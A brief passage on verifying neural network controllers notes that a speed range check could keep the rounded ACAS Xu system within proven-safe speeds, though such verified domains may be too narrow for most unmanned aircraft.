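Some verified domains are too narrow to be useful, no matter how good the fallback is. A range check on speed could keep the rounded ACAS Xu system within the speeds at which Bak and Tran proved it safe, but most unmanned aircraft never fly that fast.
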